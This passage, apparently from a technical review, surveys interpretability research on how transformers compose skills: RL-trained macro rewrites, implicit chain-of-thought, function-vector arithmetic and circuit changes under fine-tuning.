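The copy gives the same answers as the original, so it isn't new if we count only functions. But the original lookup starts from a word in the prompt, while the copy starts from a vector the network produced itself. Before training on compositions, no part of Wang and colleagues' network turned such a vector and a relation into the second fact. For single facts, the upper layers of Zhang and colleagues' networks turned finished answers into outputs instead of looking facts up.

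The copy also behaves like something training has to build. Rerouting should take little space or training, since one connection can serve every fact in a table. A second copy takes roughly as much space as the first, and the network needs separate training on each fact in it. It also has to be edited separately, which would explain why changing Spain's capital in one copy doesn't change the two-step answer. For networks trained from scratch, it therefore makes sense to count the copy as a new mechanism with old content, although connecting the bridge to it is rerouting.

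Fine-tuning a pretrained model is different because the model may already have the second copy. Many facts appear in pretraining text as the second step of a longer inference, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the facts used this way most often would be the first to get a usable copy. To compose a new fact with a fact that already has a copy, the model only needs to form a connection. If both facts are new, it also needs to form a copy, which the models in Balesni and colleagues' experiments didn't do.

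## What happens when a practised chain is compressed into one step?

A model that has practised writing "red, 3, fox" may later skip the 3 and write "fox" straight after "red". The network then no longer receives the 3 as an input token, so it has to either compute the 3 internally or produce "fox" without it.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, produced this kind of skipping under controlled conditions. They taught a small transformer to rewrite strings one step at a time, then trained it with RL on problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for it to write out.

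### Rewriting strings under a length limit

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on chains of 5 to 50 random steps, each of which changes a string written in a 20-letter alphabet. A step either expands one letter into a longer string or contracts such a string back to its letter. Each letter has one, two or three possible expansions of two to six letters, and no two rules share the same expansion, so a contraction is never ambiguous. Each line of a chain gave the string before the step, the action and the string after it.

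In the RL task, the model received a string built by expanding a single letter and had to contract it back to that letter within 256 tokens. At level 1, the ordinary solution fits within this limit. At level 2, it needs one more contraction than the limit allows, at level 3 it needs two more, and so on. RL used levels 1 to 3, while the tests went up to level 5. The model earned a reward of 1 if its lines had the right format and ended on the right letter, even if some of its rewrites broke the rules.

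Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every rewrite and sort it into one of four kinds. Suppose dff contracts to b, ae to c, and bc to a.

| Kind | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | ae → c | applies one rule |
| Macro | bae → a | ae becomes c, which gives bc, and bc becomes a |
| Parallel | dffae → bc | dff becomes b and ae becomes c in the same line |
| Spurious | ae → b | no combination of rules gives this |

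Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 test problems on levels 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it solved some problems on both levels within 16 attempts. Its early solutions consisted mostly of primitive rewrites. Macros became more common from around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitives around iteration 12,500, and parallel rewrites spread later. By the end, most of the macros it used had already appeared in its solutions at earlier checkpoints.

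The 0% on level-5 problems before RL doesn't show that the model never wrote a macro, because one answer may need several. The same is true of Yuan and colleagues' longest chains. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly conclude that the base model had the parts of the solutions but, in practice, not the complete solutions.

### Why copying successes worked less well

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts and resembles the method that Yuan and colleagues found generalised poorly. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster than RL at first but then levelled off, while RL continued to help, especially on the hardest levels. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning also tried plenty of shortcuts, but many were spurious.

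Their explanation is that this form of RL compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose n out of G attempts succeed, and a certain rewrite appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Whether RL makes the rewrite more or less likely depends on the sign of

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures, the expression is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so RL discourages the rewrite. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the invalid rewrite along with the rest of the successful attempt. The formula omits some training details. With unlimited attempts and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, so the difference comes from learning repeatedly from small samples.

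### Practising contractions in a row

The researchers also varied the pretraining data by giving contractions more or less weight. If three expansions and one contraction are possible, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 at a weight of 1 and 4/7 at a weight of 4. A higher weight makes contractions more frequent, but it also makes them more likely to follow one another.

Abdulsalam and colleagues separated these effects by building a dataset with about as many contractions as a weight of 2 produces, but fewer in a row. RL then produced few macros, much as it did after pretraining with a weight of 1. So practising contractions in a chain mattered more than how often the model saw them.

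This is consistent with the earlier finding that a few composed examples can prepare a model for RL, but it doesn't show what the model learned from the chains, because either of two things would help RL find the macro. The model may have learned to pass the result of one contraction to the next. Or it may have formed a direct association between bae and a, since a chain puts bae, bc and a close together in the text.

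### Boolean circuits in Qwen3-4B

Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge that RL could have just made the model memorise rewarded rewrites, because each macro in the grammar is a fixed string. They therefore ran a second experiment on Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters.

The model had to simplify circuits of logic gates, which combine true and false values. For example, an XOR gate outputs true only if its two inputs differ, so B XOR B is always false and A XOR false is A. A primitive step simplifies one gate, while a macro goes straight from A XOR (B XOR B) to A. The gates had meaningless names, and fine-tuning taught the model what they did and how to simplify them one at a time. RL then rewarded correct final answers of up to 128 tokens.

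Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27 of 40 circuits that required it to save one line, 20 of 40 that required two, 6 of 40 that required three and 4 of 40 that required four. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid macro, and none relied on an invalid step.

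| Macro | Required during RL | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 circuits |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model can't have memorised these macros as strings. The 7 out of 9 result is the most informative, because neither fine-tuning nor RL had required that macro. A stored rule for XOR wouldn't cover OR, but a model that silently reduces Y XOR Y to false could then apply the simplification it had learned for a single OR gate. The failure on the last macro also fits this account, because neither of its gates can be simplified alone, so there is no intermediate result to pass on.

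However, the answer to each of the first three macros is X, so the model might have learned to drop any bracket that contains the same variable twice and keep whatever is outside it. None of the macros in the table distinguishes this shortcut from composing the two simplifications. A good test would be X AND (Y XOR Y), which is always false. A model that composes the simplifications would answer "false", while a model that uses the shortcut would answer X.

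Qwen's pretraining also surely included Boolean algebra, so once the model had inferred that a meaningless name stood for XOR, it could have used simplifications it had already learned. This can't be the full explanation, because the last macro is a textbook law and the model never applied it.

### What a macro could be inside the network

Abdulsalam and colleagues checked the written lines, not the weights or activations. To write "a" after bae, the network could compute the c without writing it, then apply the rule for bc. This could be rerouting, or it could require a second copy of the rule in a later layer. Or RL could have stored a rule that maps bae directly to a, which would be a new mechanism.

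Parallel rewrites don't require either. To turn dffae into bc, the model can apply one rule when it writes the b and another when it writes the c, and neither rule depends on the other's result. It only has to contract the ae instead of copying it unchanged.

Even a macro might not be completely silent. Each line has an action between its two strings, and if the model mentions c there, it has written down the intermediate result. The researchers classified rewrites by comparing the strings, so anyone looking for silent composition should first check whether the actions mention c.

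### Networks trained to drop their steps

Other researchers have deliberately removed written steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) introduced a method that starts with full written solutions and deletes more of their tokens at each stage of training, until the model has to answer directly. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained models on progressively shorter solutions in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (2024) and found that the models could skip steps without losing accuracy. Several groups have since studied the internals of models that learned to work without written steps.

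In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yu (2024) studied a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained by the gradual method to solve short chains of additions and subtractions. Simple classifiers could read the intermediate results from the activations, and each result appeared in later layers than the one before. Yu didn't test whether the model uses these results. On five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before it reached the last steps, and its accuracy was 5%, compared with 78% on three-step problems. Reversing the order of the equations cut accuracy on three-step problems to 14%.

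Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found a different arrangement in a two-layer transformer. It learned to multiply two four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy when they gradually removed the written steps during training, compared with less than 1% when they trained it on answers alone. For 12 × 34, the written steps would be 12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360 and a total of 408. The trained network instead gathers the pairs of digits used to calculate each digit of the answer. For the tens digit of 408, these would be 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, plus any carry from 2 × 4. Attention heads in the first layer collect pairs of digits and store the information at earlier positions, and heads in the second layer retrieve it.

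So this network didn't just run the written steps silently. Bai and colleagues also reached 99% accuracy without any written steps, by training some attention heads to predict a running sum. The written steps seem to have helped training find a good solution, but they weren't the only way to reach it. The evidence about the mechanism comes mainly from examining attention patterns and activations, so it is weaker than evidence from a patching experiment would be.

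Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, provide more evidence that a network doesn't need a separate layer for each step. They trained transformers to add up to 25 numbers on a clock face, first writing out each running total and then gradually omitting the totals. Even one-layer networks sometimes learned to give the final total directly. For a fixed number of parameters, making the network wider helped more than making it deeper. However, when the numbers came from a different distribution than in training, networks that had stopped writing the running totals did much worse than those that wrote them out.

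Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to stop writing out its intermediate steps. The task is to determine whether the number of 1s in a hidden set of positions is odd or even. When the network writes its steps, attention combines the latest result with one new input. After training removes the steps, attention adds up all the relevant inputs at once. The MLP is fixed and already gives the right answer for any total, so the change is purely rerouting. In the experiments, the MLP could change too, and Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that it learned to handle longer sums only for typical inputs. If so, removing the steps changed what the MLP computes, which counts as a new mechanism.

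A network can also carry out each step in a separate layer. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, trained a four-layer network on the same odd-or-even task, and each layer learned to combine pairs of results from the layer below. But they had assigned the steps to layers in advance by restricting what each layer could read and update, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce this arrangement.

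### Swapping the intermediate result

Replacing an intermediate result is the best way to find out whether a network uses it. Liang and Pan (2026) did this in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* with a model that had learned from written steps but produced six internal vectors in their place. The model received three numbers, multiplied the first two and added 1, then multiplied the result by the third and added 1, keeping the remainder after division by 50 each time.

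They replaced activations near the start of the six vectors with those from a problem that had a different intermediate result but the same third number. This usually changed the model's answer, so the model was using the intermediate result. The new activations can't simply have contained the other problem's answer, because the third number reached the answer by a separate route.

On chains of four or more steps, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results, partly because the task itself discards information. Multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so a single step can erase most of the information from earlier steps. When they divided by a prime number instead, which prevents this loss, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate result became unreadable.

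Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, used a related test on a network trained to solve chains of arithmetic without writing any steps. They changed the early numbers but kept the result of the second step the same. Patching in activations from the changed problem had little effect from the third step onwards, which suggests that the later steps used the result rather than the original numbers. The network learned to do this only when the equations always appeared in the order of calculation. With shuffled equations, it learned a shortcut that failed when a variable was being subtracted.

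The same approach would work for Abdulsalam and colleagues' macros. Suppose hk contracts to f, bf to d, and mf to p. We could save the activation that represents f while the model turns mhk into p, then insert it in place of the one for c while the model processes bae. If the model composes silently, its answer should change from a to d, because bf contracts to d. The patch can't have copied d from the other run, because the answer there was p.

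If bae → a is a stored rule, there is no c for the network to use, and the patch shouldn't produce d. The training data would have to exclude bhk, though, or the model might also have stored a rule from bhk to d. Editing the rule for bc wouldn't settle the question, because a macro that kept its old answer could rely on either a stored rule or a second copy of the bc rule.

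## Can internal task representations be combined to produce a composed task?

Patching can change which task a model performs, as well as the intermediate result it uses. Researchers can save an activation that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and add it to the model's activations while it reads a prompt with no examples of that task. Adding the activations for two tasks might make the model chain the tasks without any change to its weights.

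### How to extract a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023) used prompts that show a task through ten examples, such as "hot: cold, up: down", and end with a new input. The model has to infer the task from the examples, so its activations at the final token should represent the task. The researchers looked for this representation in the attention heads.

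1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the final token.
2. They shuffled the example answers so that the prompts no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They repeated this for every head and many tasks, and kept the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, they kept 10 of the 448 heads.
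4. For each task, they added up the average outputs of those heads. The sum is the task's function vector.

They then added the vector to the residual stream at the final token of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way up the network. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that vectors work best at a similar depth. Across six tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, the vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only inputs that the model got right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector recovers.

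The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but when given the vector for capitals, it writes "you think of Amsterdam".

The vector seems to trigger the task rather than perform it. It loses most of its effect when added about two-thirds of the way up the network, where few layers remain to perform the task. It also can't be a simple shift from input to answer, like the one that fitted some of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks. If adding a vector v turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would leave "big" unchanged, so v would have to be zero. The vector also does more than make certain answer words more likely. Todd and colleagues built a new vector that favoured the same top 100 words as the antonym vector, but its accuracy was 5%, compared with 48% for the original.

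*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) independently introduced a closely related representation, the task vector, which is the model's whole activation at the token before the answer. "Task vector" can also mean a direction in a model's weights, like the weight changes that Yin and colleagues merged.

### Capital of the last country

Todd and colleagues tested composition with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France) and giving the capital of the first item (Rome). They then built a vector for the capital of the last item, which should produce Paris:

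v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy).

This works if each vector is the sum of two parts, one specifying which item to read and the other specifying what to do with it. The parts for "first" and "copy" then cancel, leaving those for "last" and "capital".

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on six of the eight tasks when it uses this vector, ten examples in the prompt, or a vector extracted directly from the composed task.

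| Task for the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Vector from arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give its first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Give the plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The arithmetic sometimes did better than the examples, but it nearly failed on antonyms and French. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the arithmetic did at least as well as the extracted vector on all eight tasks. It scored 94% on both capitals and past tenses, but only 17% on French, compared with 84% for ten examples. The extracted vector scored only 13% on French, so the problem is probably in the vectors rather than the arithmetic. Accuracy also varied between models. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the arithmetic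 scored 37% on capitals, compared with 73% for the extracted vector.

This is weaker evidence for composition than it looks, because giving the capital of the first item is already a composed task. The arithmetic only replaces "first" with "last" in a two-step task the model could already perform. The steps can also be done in either order, since converting every country to its capital and then taking the last item still gives Paris. Todd and colleagues suggest that the method may depend on the model having separate mechanisms for selecting a word and transforming it.

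### Adding two separate tasks

In *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each of four tasks, using ten examples per task, and added it in layer 4 of Llama 3 8B. They then summed pairs of these vectors and compared each sum with a vector trained on ten examples of the composed task. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one.

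| Composed task | Sum of the two vectors | Vector trained on the composed task |
|---|---|---|
| French for the antonym | 32% | 55% |
| German for the antonym | 24% | 55% |
| French for a synonym | 64% | 77% |
| German for a synonym | 60% | 78% |

The antonym vector alone scored 51% and the French vector alone scored 80%. If the two steps were independent, both would succeed 41% of the time, so the sum's 32% is fairly good. The synonym results are less convincing. The synonym vector alone scored only 35%, but the sums that include it scored 60% or more. A word and its synonym often share a translation, so a model could get many of these right by translating the original word directly.

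The right-hand column shows that one vector in one layer can trigger a two-step task, so when the sum does worse, the reason can't be that a single vector is never enough.

### What a sum leaves out

Adding vectors gives the same result in either order, but applying functions often doesn't. Qu's experiments use two operations, moving the first digit of a string to the end and adding three to the first digit. Starting from 12345, moving and then adding gives 53451, but adding and then moving gives 23454. The sum of the two vectors is the same for both orders, so it can't specify which answer we want. Nguyen and colleagues' tasks mostly avoid this problem, because taking a word's antonym and then translating it into French usually gives the same result as translating the word first and then taking the antonym.

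Sometimes the functions themselves determine the order. In the earlier example, f takes colours and g takes numbers, so the model can only start with f. It still has to store the 3 and apply g to it. The summed vector can't contain the 3, because the vector is the same for every colour. It also specifies both functions at the same position and layer, with nothing to make g run after f. The remaining layers have to produce the 3 and then use it, which they can do only if the network already has a suitable route. It probably has one for antonyms and translation, since Khandelwal and Pavlick saw the antonym appear inside the network before its translation.

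A network can represent the order of two functions by applying the second one in later layers. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found an example using prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the correct answer is 7. The model has to add the numbers and then add one, without writing down the ordinary sum. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, answered correctly 86% of the time after 16 examples.

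Their patching experiments suggest that earlier layers compute the ordinary sum and a few late attention heads add the extra 1. When they replaced the outputs of six of these heads with outputs from ordinary addition, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Adding the outputs of nine late heads to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=" pushed the answer from 3 towards 4, so the combined outputs act like a function vector for the second step. In Llama 2 7B, the corresponding heads are in layers 29–31, while all of Todd and colleagues' heads are below layer 20.

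The same six heads also helped Gemma shift multiple-choice answers by one letter and solve simple letter ciphers. This looks like rerouting without further training, because the examples in the prompt cause an existing function to act on a new intermediate result. Gemma did less well when the second step depended on a condition. In base-8 addition, which uses only the digits 0–7, the ordinary sum needs correcting only if a column adds up to 8 or more, and Gemma got more than 80% of those cases wrong.

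Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, give a theoretical account of how such a sequence could work. In their small trained transformers, each layer adds to the function vector, and the partly built vector determines what information the next layer gathers from the examples. A vector built up this way can direct a series of steps more easily than a finished sum added all at once.

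### The limits of a single task vector

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector works like one example blended from all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer, a single example with input a and output b gives the map W = baᵀ, which turns every input into a multiple of b. Suppose this map turns x into y and y into x. Then both are multiples of b, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the map twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. The map can therefore swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites.

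A test on Llama 7B combined tasks with their inverses. For example, the model had to turn lower-case letters into capitals and capitals into lower case. With ten examples in the prompt, it did this perfectly. The task vector scored 91% and 99% on the two directions separately but only 55% on the combined task, where it usually produced the right letter but not reliably in the right case. It did well at copying (98%) and fairly well at antonyms (73%), the two exceptions the theory predicts.

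The failure is clear, but the theory can't fully explain it. Taken literally, such a map couldn't turn a into A and b into B either, because both outputs would be multiples of the same vector. The real network's later layers must therefore do more than the simplified model allows. A simpler explanation is that the vector blends two instructions but contains no information about when to use each. Composition could fail for the same reason, because it requires the model to switch functions partway through.

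*One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) tested task vectors on 3,096 tasks. They worked well for some single-step tasks, such as turning a sentence into a command, but usually failed on tasks with several parts, such as classifying every item in a list. In a closer study, Llama 3 8B had to extract a car's colour, city and model from a description, in that order. A single vector added before the answer barely helped. Using a separate vector for each part, taken from the matching position in an example about a different car, raised the average probability of the correct colour from 2% to 61% and of the correct city from 54% to 93%.

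The vector for "colour" came from a different car, so it must have represented the attribute to look for, not a particular colour to write. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) similarly reports that effective vectors tend to appear only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. This suits written reasoning, where each step has its own position and can have its own vector. But finding the city doesn't require knowing the colour, so the car task uses several separate skills and doesn't apply one to the result of another.

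### When examples of each skill get in the way

A prompt can also combine tasks directly by showing examples of each skill and leaving the model to chain them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 open models and nine composed tasks. In one task, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words". Given "* Rich Humble #", the model should answer "Proud Poor". The prompts mixed examples of the separate skills with up to ten examples of the composed task.

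More composed examples helped, but more examples of the separate skills usually made the models worse at composing them. Llama 13B's accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points as the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30. The models often applied only one of the two skills, and adding examples of a skill made them more likely to apply that skill alone.

Function vectors suggest a possible explanation. According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, each example contributes a small task signal, and the model represents the task as roughly a weighted sum of these signals. If examples of the separate skills contribute to the same sum, they could shift it away from the composed task. Liu and colleagues compared attention outputs rather than function vectors, so their results don't test this directly. They did find very similar attention outputs for composed and single-skill questions in a task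 the model did badly on.

Showing the intermediate step in the composed examples didn't reliably help. With "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote the opposites, "Shrink Disrespect", but then applied both skills again instead of only swapping the words. Labelling the steps worked better. For instance, an example of replacing words with their opposites became steps 1 and 2 of a longer solution, with question marks for the missing step 3. Average accuracy across the 12 models was 64% with ordinary examples, 67% with the intermediate step shown and 73% with labelled steps. The labels add no new skill, so part of the difficulty was knowing where each skill belonged in the solution.

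### What a successful sum would show

Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to references in a computer program, which point to a function without containing its code. If adding two function vectors makes a model compose the functions, the model must already contain the mechanisms for both and a connection between them. In the example of red and fox, training would then only have had to activate an existing connection.

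A vector trained on the composed task is weaker evidence than a plain sum of vectors for separate skills, which uses no composed examples. Nguyen and colleagues' trained vectors contain 4,096 adjustable numbers, which could encode something about the answers as well as select a function. The same concern applies to steering vectors trained by RL.

A failed sum shows much less, because the vectors may be poor representations of the tasks. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers that could learn tasks from examples but often had only weak or scattered task vectors. Whether a usable vector formed depended on the prompt format. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that function vectors didn't work in Gemma 3 models, perhaps because they were too small relative to the residual stream.

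So far, vector arithmetic has worked best on pairs of skills whose order hardly matters, and mostly on tasks that models could already do at least some of the time when given examples. A harder test would use a model like Yuan and colleagues' before RL on pairs, which knew the string functions but rarely chained them. If adding vectors for two of those functions at different layers made the model apply the functions in the intended order, that would be strong evidence that RL only had to teach it when to use a route it already had.

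## Does fine-tuning change a circuit's parts or its connections?

If training only reroutes information, a circuit should keep its components and change the connections between them. Several groups have tested this by comparing circuits, first between tasks and then before and after fine-tuning. The earliest results suggested that networks reuse most of their existing components.

### Two tasks that use mostly the same heads

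*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium, without any fine-tuning. In the first, the prompt states that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the correct output is "Matthew". In the second, the prompt lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the correct output is the colour of one of them.

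They used path patching to find the heads that most affect the answer directly, then the heads that most affect those heads, and so on backwards. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word, middle heads use it to direct attention, and late heads copy a word from the prompt into the answer. At a threshold of the top 2% of heads, 32 heads appeared in at least one circuit and 25 of them (78%) appeared in both. The circuits differ mainly in their middle heads. In the task with names, three heads steer the copying heads' attention away from certain words, while in the task with colours, three other heads steer it towards certain words.

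Tasks don't always overlap this much. A third task, completing a range of years, shared only 22% of its components with the colour task and 17% with the name task. But counting shared heads can also miss reuse. When Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the colour and name tasks in larger models, they found five in common in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL, although several of the GPT2-XL heads performed the same function in both tasks.

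GPT2-Medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The three heads that mark names to ignore were active in this task too, but they spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. The researchers rerouted the circuit by hand, forcing these heads, and a fourth that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. That score isn't impressive, because the researchers had in effect marked the wrong colours for the model. More importantly, the copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names, although the researchers hadn't changed those heads.

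Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model can't do this by itself because it identifies the object the question is about too late for the heads that need that information. Biran and colleagues proposed the same kind of timing problem for two-step questions.

### One circuit in four models

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked whether a circuit survives fine-tuning. Their prompts describe seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in box F"), and the model must say what one box contains. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic rather than box problems reached 82%.

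The researchers found the circuit by path patching, with replacement signals from prompts that had random objects, labels and questions. If p is the normal probability of the right object and p′ is its probability after the replacement, the path's score is

(p′ − p) / p.

A path that lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 scores −0.75. They kept the paths with the most negative scores, which left 72 heads in four groups. The early groups find the position of the right object in the list, another group carries that position to the end of the prompt, and the last group uses it to fetch the object.

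They then kept these 72 heads and all MLP layers, and replaced each remaining head's output with its average. They did this in Llama and in three fine-tuned versions of it, without searching for the circuit again.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
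| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%. The heads also kept the same functions. In all four models, taking a prompt whose answer came third in the list and patching in its activations for the position-carrying heads pushed the model towards the third object.

When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models directly, they found 175 heads in each and concluded that fine-tuning had added components. This conclusion is weaker than the rest because their method limited Llama's circuit to 90 heads, even if more took part. They started with the 90 highest-ranked heads in Llama and the 200 highest-ranked in the arithmetic models, then removed heads that contributed less than 1%.

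Another of their tests suggests that many of the "added" heads were already useful. They ran Goat's 175-head circuit with the original Llama's weights, and it scored 77%, higher than both Llama's own 72-head circuit and the whole model. This is probably because the ablation also removed some heads that work against the right answer.

To find where the improvement came from, they introduced cross-model patching, which involves running the original and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copying the output of a group of heads from the fine-tuned model into the original. Copying the last group, which fetches the object, raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the heads that carry the position also helped considerably. This works only if the two models represent the information in compatible ways, so it is good evidence that training kept the existing mechanism.

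It doesn't show which heads training changed, though, because a head's output depends on its input as well as its weights. A copied output therefore includes any improvement made earlier in the network. The last group writes the answer, so almost any improvement would show up there.

### Connections change more than components

Llama could already do the box task fairly well, and the fine-tuning wasn't aimed at it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that training might change more in a model that starts out bad at the task it trains on. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on each of five arithmetic tasks. The table gives its accuracy before and after training with LoRA.

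| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing number sequences | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiples | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating linear functions | 32.0% | 98.6% |

Path patching is too slow to test every connection in a model of this size, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of all the connections at once. The model reads a normal prompt and a corrupted one, for example with a plus sign changed to a minus. For each connection, the method takes the difference between the signals in the two runs, e′ − e. It multiplies this by the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in the signal. Wang and colleagues averaged the gradient over five points between the two runs, g₁ to g₅, so the score is

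|(e′ − e) · (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ + g₅) / 5|.

If the signal changes by (2, −1) and the average gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the score is |0.6 − 0.1| = 0.5. A connection scores zero if its signal is the same in both runs, or if the output doesn't depend on that signal.

They treated the top 5% of connections as the circuit and repeated the search at ten checkpoints during training. They counted how many connections and components entered or left the circuit between checkpoints, as a share of the number in the initial circuit. On the three tasks they highlight, connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. Connections also changed more than components when they trained all the weights, and in two larger models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reorganising connections.

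We would expect this from rerouting, but the measure is biased towards that result. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. If a head has ten connections in the circuit and training replaces five of them, half its connections have changed but the head counts as unchanged. Random noise in the scores would produce the same pattern. A useful baseline would be the ratio between two searches on the same model with different prompts.

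A more serious problem is that a connection's score depends on what the components at each end compute. Suppose an MLP layer already in the circuit learns an entirely new function. Its output changes, so the scores of its outgoing connections change, but no component has joined the circuit. The count would record this new mechanism as a change in connections. Detecting the mechanism would require a finer comparison, such as one between the features in the two models.

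The circuits from before fine-tuning are also hard to interpret, because the model mostly gave wrong answers then. The addition circuit captured 77.5% of the model's behaviour at that stage, but much of that behaviour consisted of mistakes. Part of the measured change may therefore be the model moving from guessing to calculating.

The scores do have some practical value. Wang and colleagues gave more trainable parameters to the five layers whose connections changed most, and accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five randomly chosen layers. The method therefore finds layers where extra capacity helps, whether training uses it to build new parts or to reconnect existing ones.

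### The circuit for (61 − 45) × 45

Wang and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of composition. They fine-tuned the model on problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, giving only the final answer. Before fine-tuning, it solved 0.9% of these problems, although it could solve 46.9% of addition and subtraction problems up to 100 and 39.8% of multiplication and division problems. If it had been able to chain the two skills, with independent errors, it would have solved about 19% of the combined problems. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them to 60–67%, depending on the method.

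They then merged the circuits for the two single steps and compared the result with the circuit for the two-step problems. The table shows how many of the highest-scoring connections each pair shared.

| Circuits compared | Of the top 100 | Of the top 500 | Of the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and two-step problems | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
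| Addition/subtraction and sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

They infer that the union approximates the circuit for the composed task. If so, a network needs little more than its existing parts to compose skills.

The comparison isn't a fair test of this. The union draws its top 100 connections from two circuits, while each control compares only two single-task circuits and leaves out the two-step circuit. A fair test would also compare the two-step circuit with each single-step circuit alone. If the multiplication and division circuit alone shared 69 connections with the two-step circuit, adding the subtraction circuit would not have increased the overlap. The multiplication prompts also open with the same instruction as the two-step prompts, so some of the shared connections probably process that instruction. A union of circuits from two unrelated tasks would be another useful control.

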